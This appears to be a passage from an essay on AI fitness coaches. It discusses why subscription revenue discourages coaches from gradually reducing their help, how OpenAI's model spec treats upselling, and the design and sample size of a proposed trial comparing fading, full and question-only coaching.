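A company that sells an AI coach by subscription has a financial reason not to reduce its help gradually. Suppose the coach costs £10 a month. A user who learns to manage alone and cancels after three months pays £30. If 15% of the other users cancel each month, they stay for nearly seven months on average and pay about £67 each. To make up the difference, each user who learns to manage alone would have to refer more than one new customer, assuming those customers also leave after three months.

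Many people stop using coaching apps early whatever the company does, which weakens this incentive. The company loses nothing by preparing someone to continue without the app if they would have cancelled in the second month anyway. Some people in the joint-pain programme would have liked occasional check-ins after the coaching ended, and a company could charge for these. If an employer or insurer paid the company according to how active people were a year later, it would earn as much from someone who had cancelled as from an equally active subscriber.

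But companies usually track the figures they can easily collect. Chi and colleagues cite a 2026 review which found that systems for changing behaviour often aim to keep people engaged with the technology rather than to help them make the behaviour their own. They also cite a 2019 review of popular exercise apps, which found that specific goals and time frames were common, but help with planning, adjusting the difficulty and reconsidering the goal was limited or missing. Language models have since made all three much easier to provide, but that alone doesn't give companies a reason to provide them.

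In 2025, OpenAI barred its models from pursuing revenue or upselling as a goal. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also says it intends to optimise for benefit to the user, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But it is hard to decide which time is non-beneficial. The extra time that people in Bloom spent with the chatty coach didn't make them measurably more active, but some of them enjoyed exercise more, so a company could classify that time as beneficial or non-beneficial.

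These commitments also cover only the company that makes them, so a firm that builds a coach on that company's model still chooses the coach's streaks, notifications and prices. Liu and colleagues argue that surface-level changes won't be enough, and that developers need to build AI systems to increase people's long-term abilities. But Maier and colleagues tested feedback that made people request fewer answers and do better alone, which suggests that fairly small changes can help a little.

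### A trial that could guide the design

The trial would randomly assign inactive adults to four groups for twelve weeks. The first would get an AI coach that plans, reminds, logs and encourages. The second would get the same coach, but its help would gradually fade, as it does for the walker. The third would get an AI that only asks questions, so the person supplies every goal and plan. The fourth would get no AI, just a leaflet with ordinary advice on exercise.

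At the end of month three, the researchers randomly choose half of each of the three AI groups to lose the coach completely. The other half keep it, and those among them in the fading group can ask for more help again. This makes seven groups in all. The researchers measure everyone at 3, 6 and 12 months. For those who lose the coach, that is just before the withdrawal, then three and nine months after it.

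| Groups to compare at 6 and 12 months | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Full help, then withdrawn, against no AI | Whether losing a coach leaves people worse or better off than never having had one |
| Full help, kept, against no AI | Whether a coach still works when people can keep it |
| Fading help, then withdrawn, against full help, then withdrawn | Whether fading prepares people for the end |
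| Elicitation only, then withdrawn, against full help, then withdrawn | Whether it matters who did the deciding |

The main outcome should be activity recorded by a sensor, because people who feel attached to a coach may overstate how much they exercise. Everyone should wear the same device for two weeks at each follow-up, with the step count hidden, since seeing it is a form of help. Researchers should pay people for wearing the device, not for walking. They should also follow everyone who deletes the app, because the app can't record what those people do afterward.

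The trial has to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)².

If daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000 and the trial aims to detect a difference of 700 steps a day, about what older chatbots added, it needs 294 people per group, or roughly 2,060 across seven groups. If 30% drop out before the last measurement, researchers need to recruit about 3,000. Measuring steps beforehand and adjusting for them would reduce that number. The trial would be much larger than Bloom's, which had 54 people, but a company that sells both a watch and a coach would already have much of the equipment, including a watch that keeps recording after the coaching subscription ends.

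How the coach is withdrawn and how walking is measured could both distort the result. Liu and colleagues took the chatbot away without warning. That makes sense in a 15-minute session, but after three months it would be unkind and unlike a real cancellation. People should know from the start that they might lose the coach, and get a week's notice if they do. They may prepare for the loss, though, so the trial would measure the effect of an expected withdrawal. Also, a sensor can't distinguish someone who finds walking harder from someone who has lost interest. At each follow-up, people could take the same ten-minute walk and rate how hard it felt. If those who had lost the coach rated it harder than those who never had one, this would support the idea that getting help makes it feel harder to continue alone.

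The trial should also recruit enough people with chronic illness or disability to analyse their results separately. Researchers shouldn't force them to go without a coach during a flare-up, but could let them restart it at any time and record how many do so and when. If many restarted and then stayed active, companies would have a good reason to offer that group lasting support by default.

Before seeing any data, the researchers should write down what each result would change. If people who lose full help end up less active than those who never had a coach, and people whose help faded don't, coaches should fade their help by default for users who may cancel. If people who lose full help do about as well as those who never had it, and those who keep it do much better, fading isn't worth the trouble, and companies should focus on making the coach cheap enough to keep.
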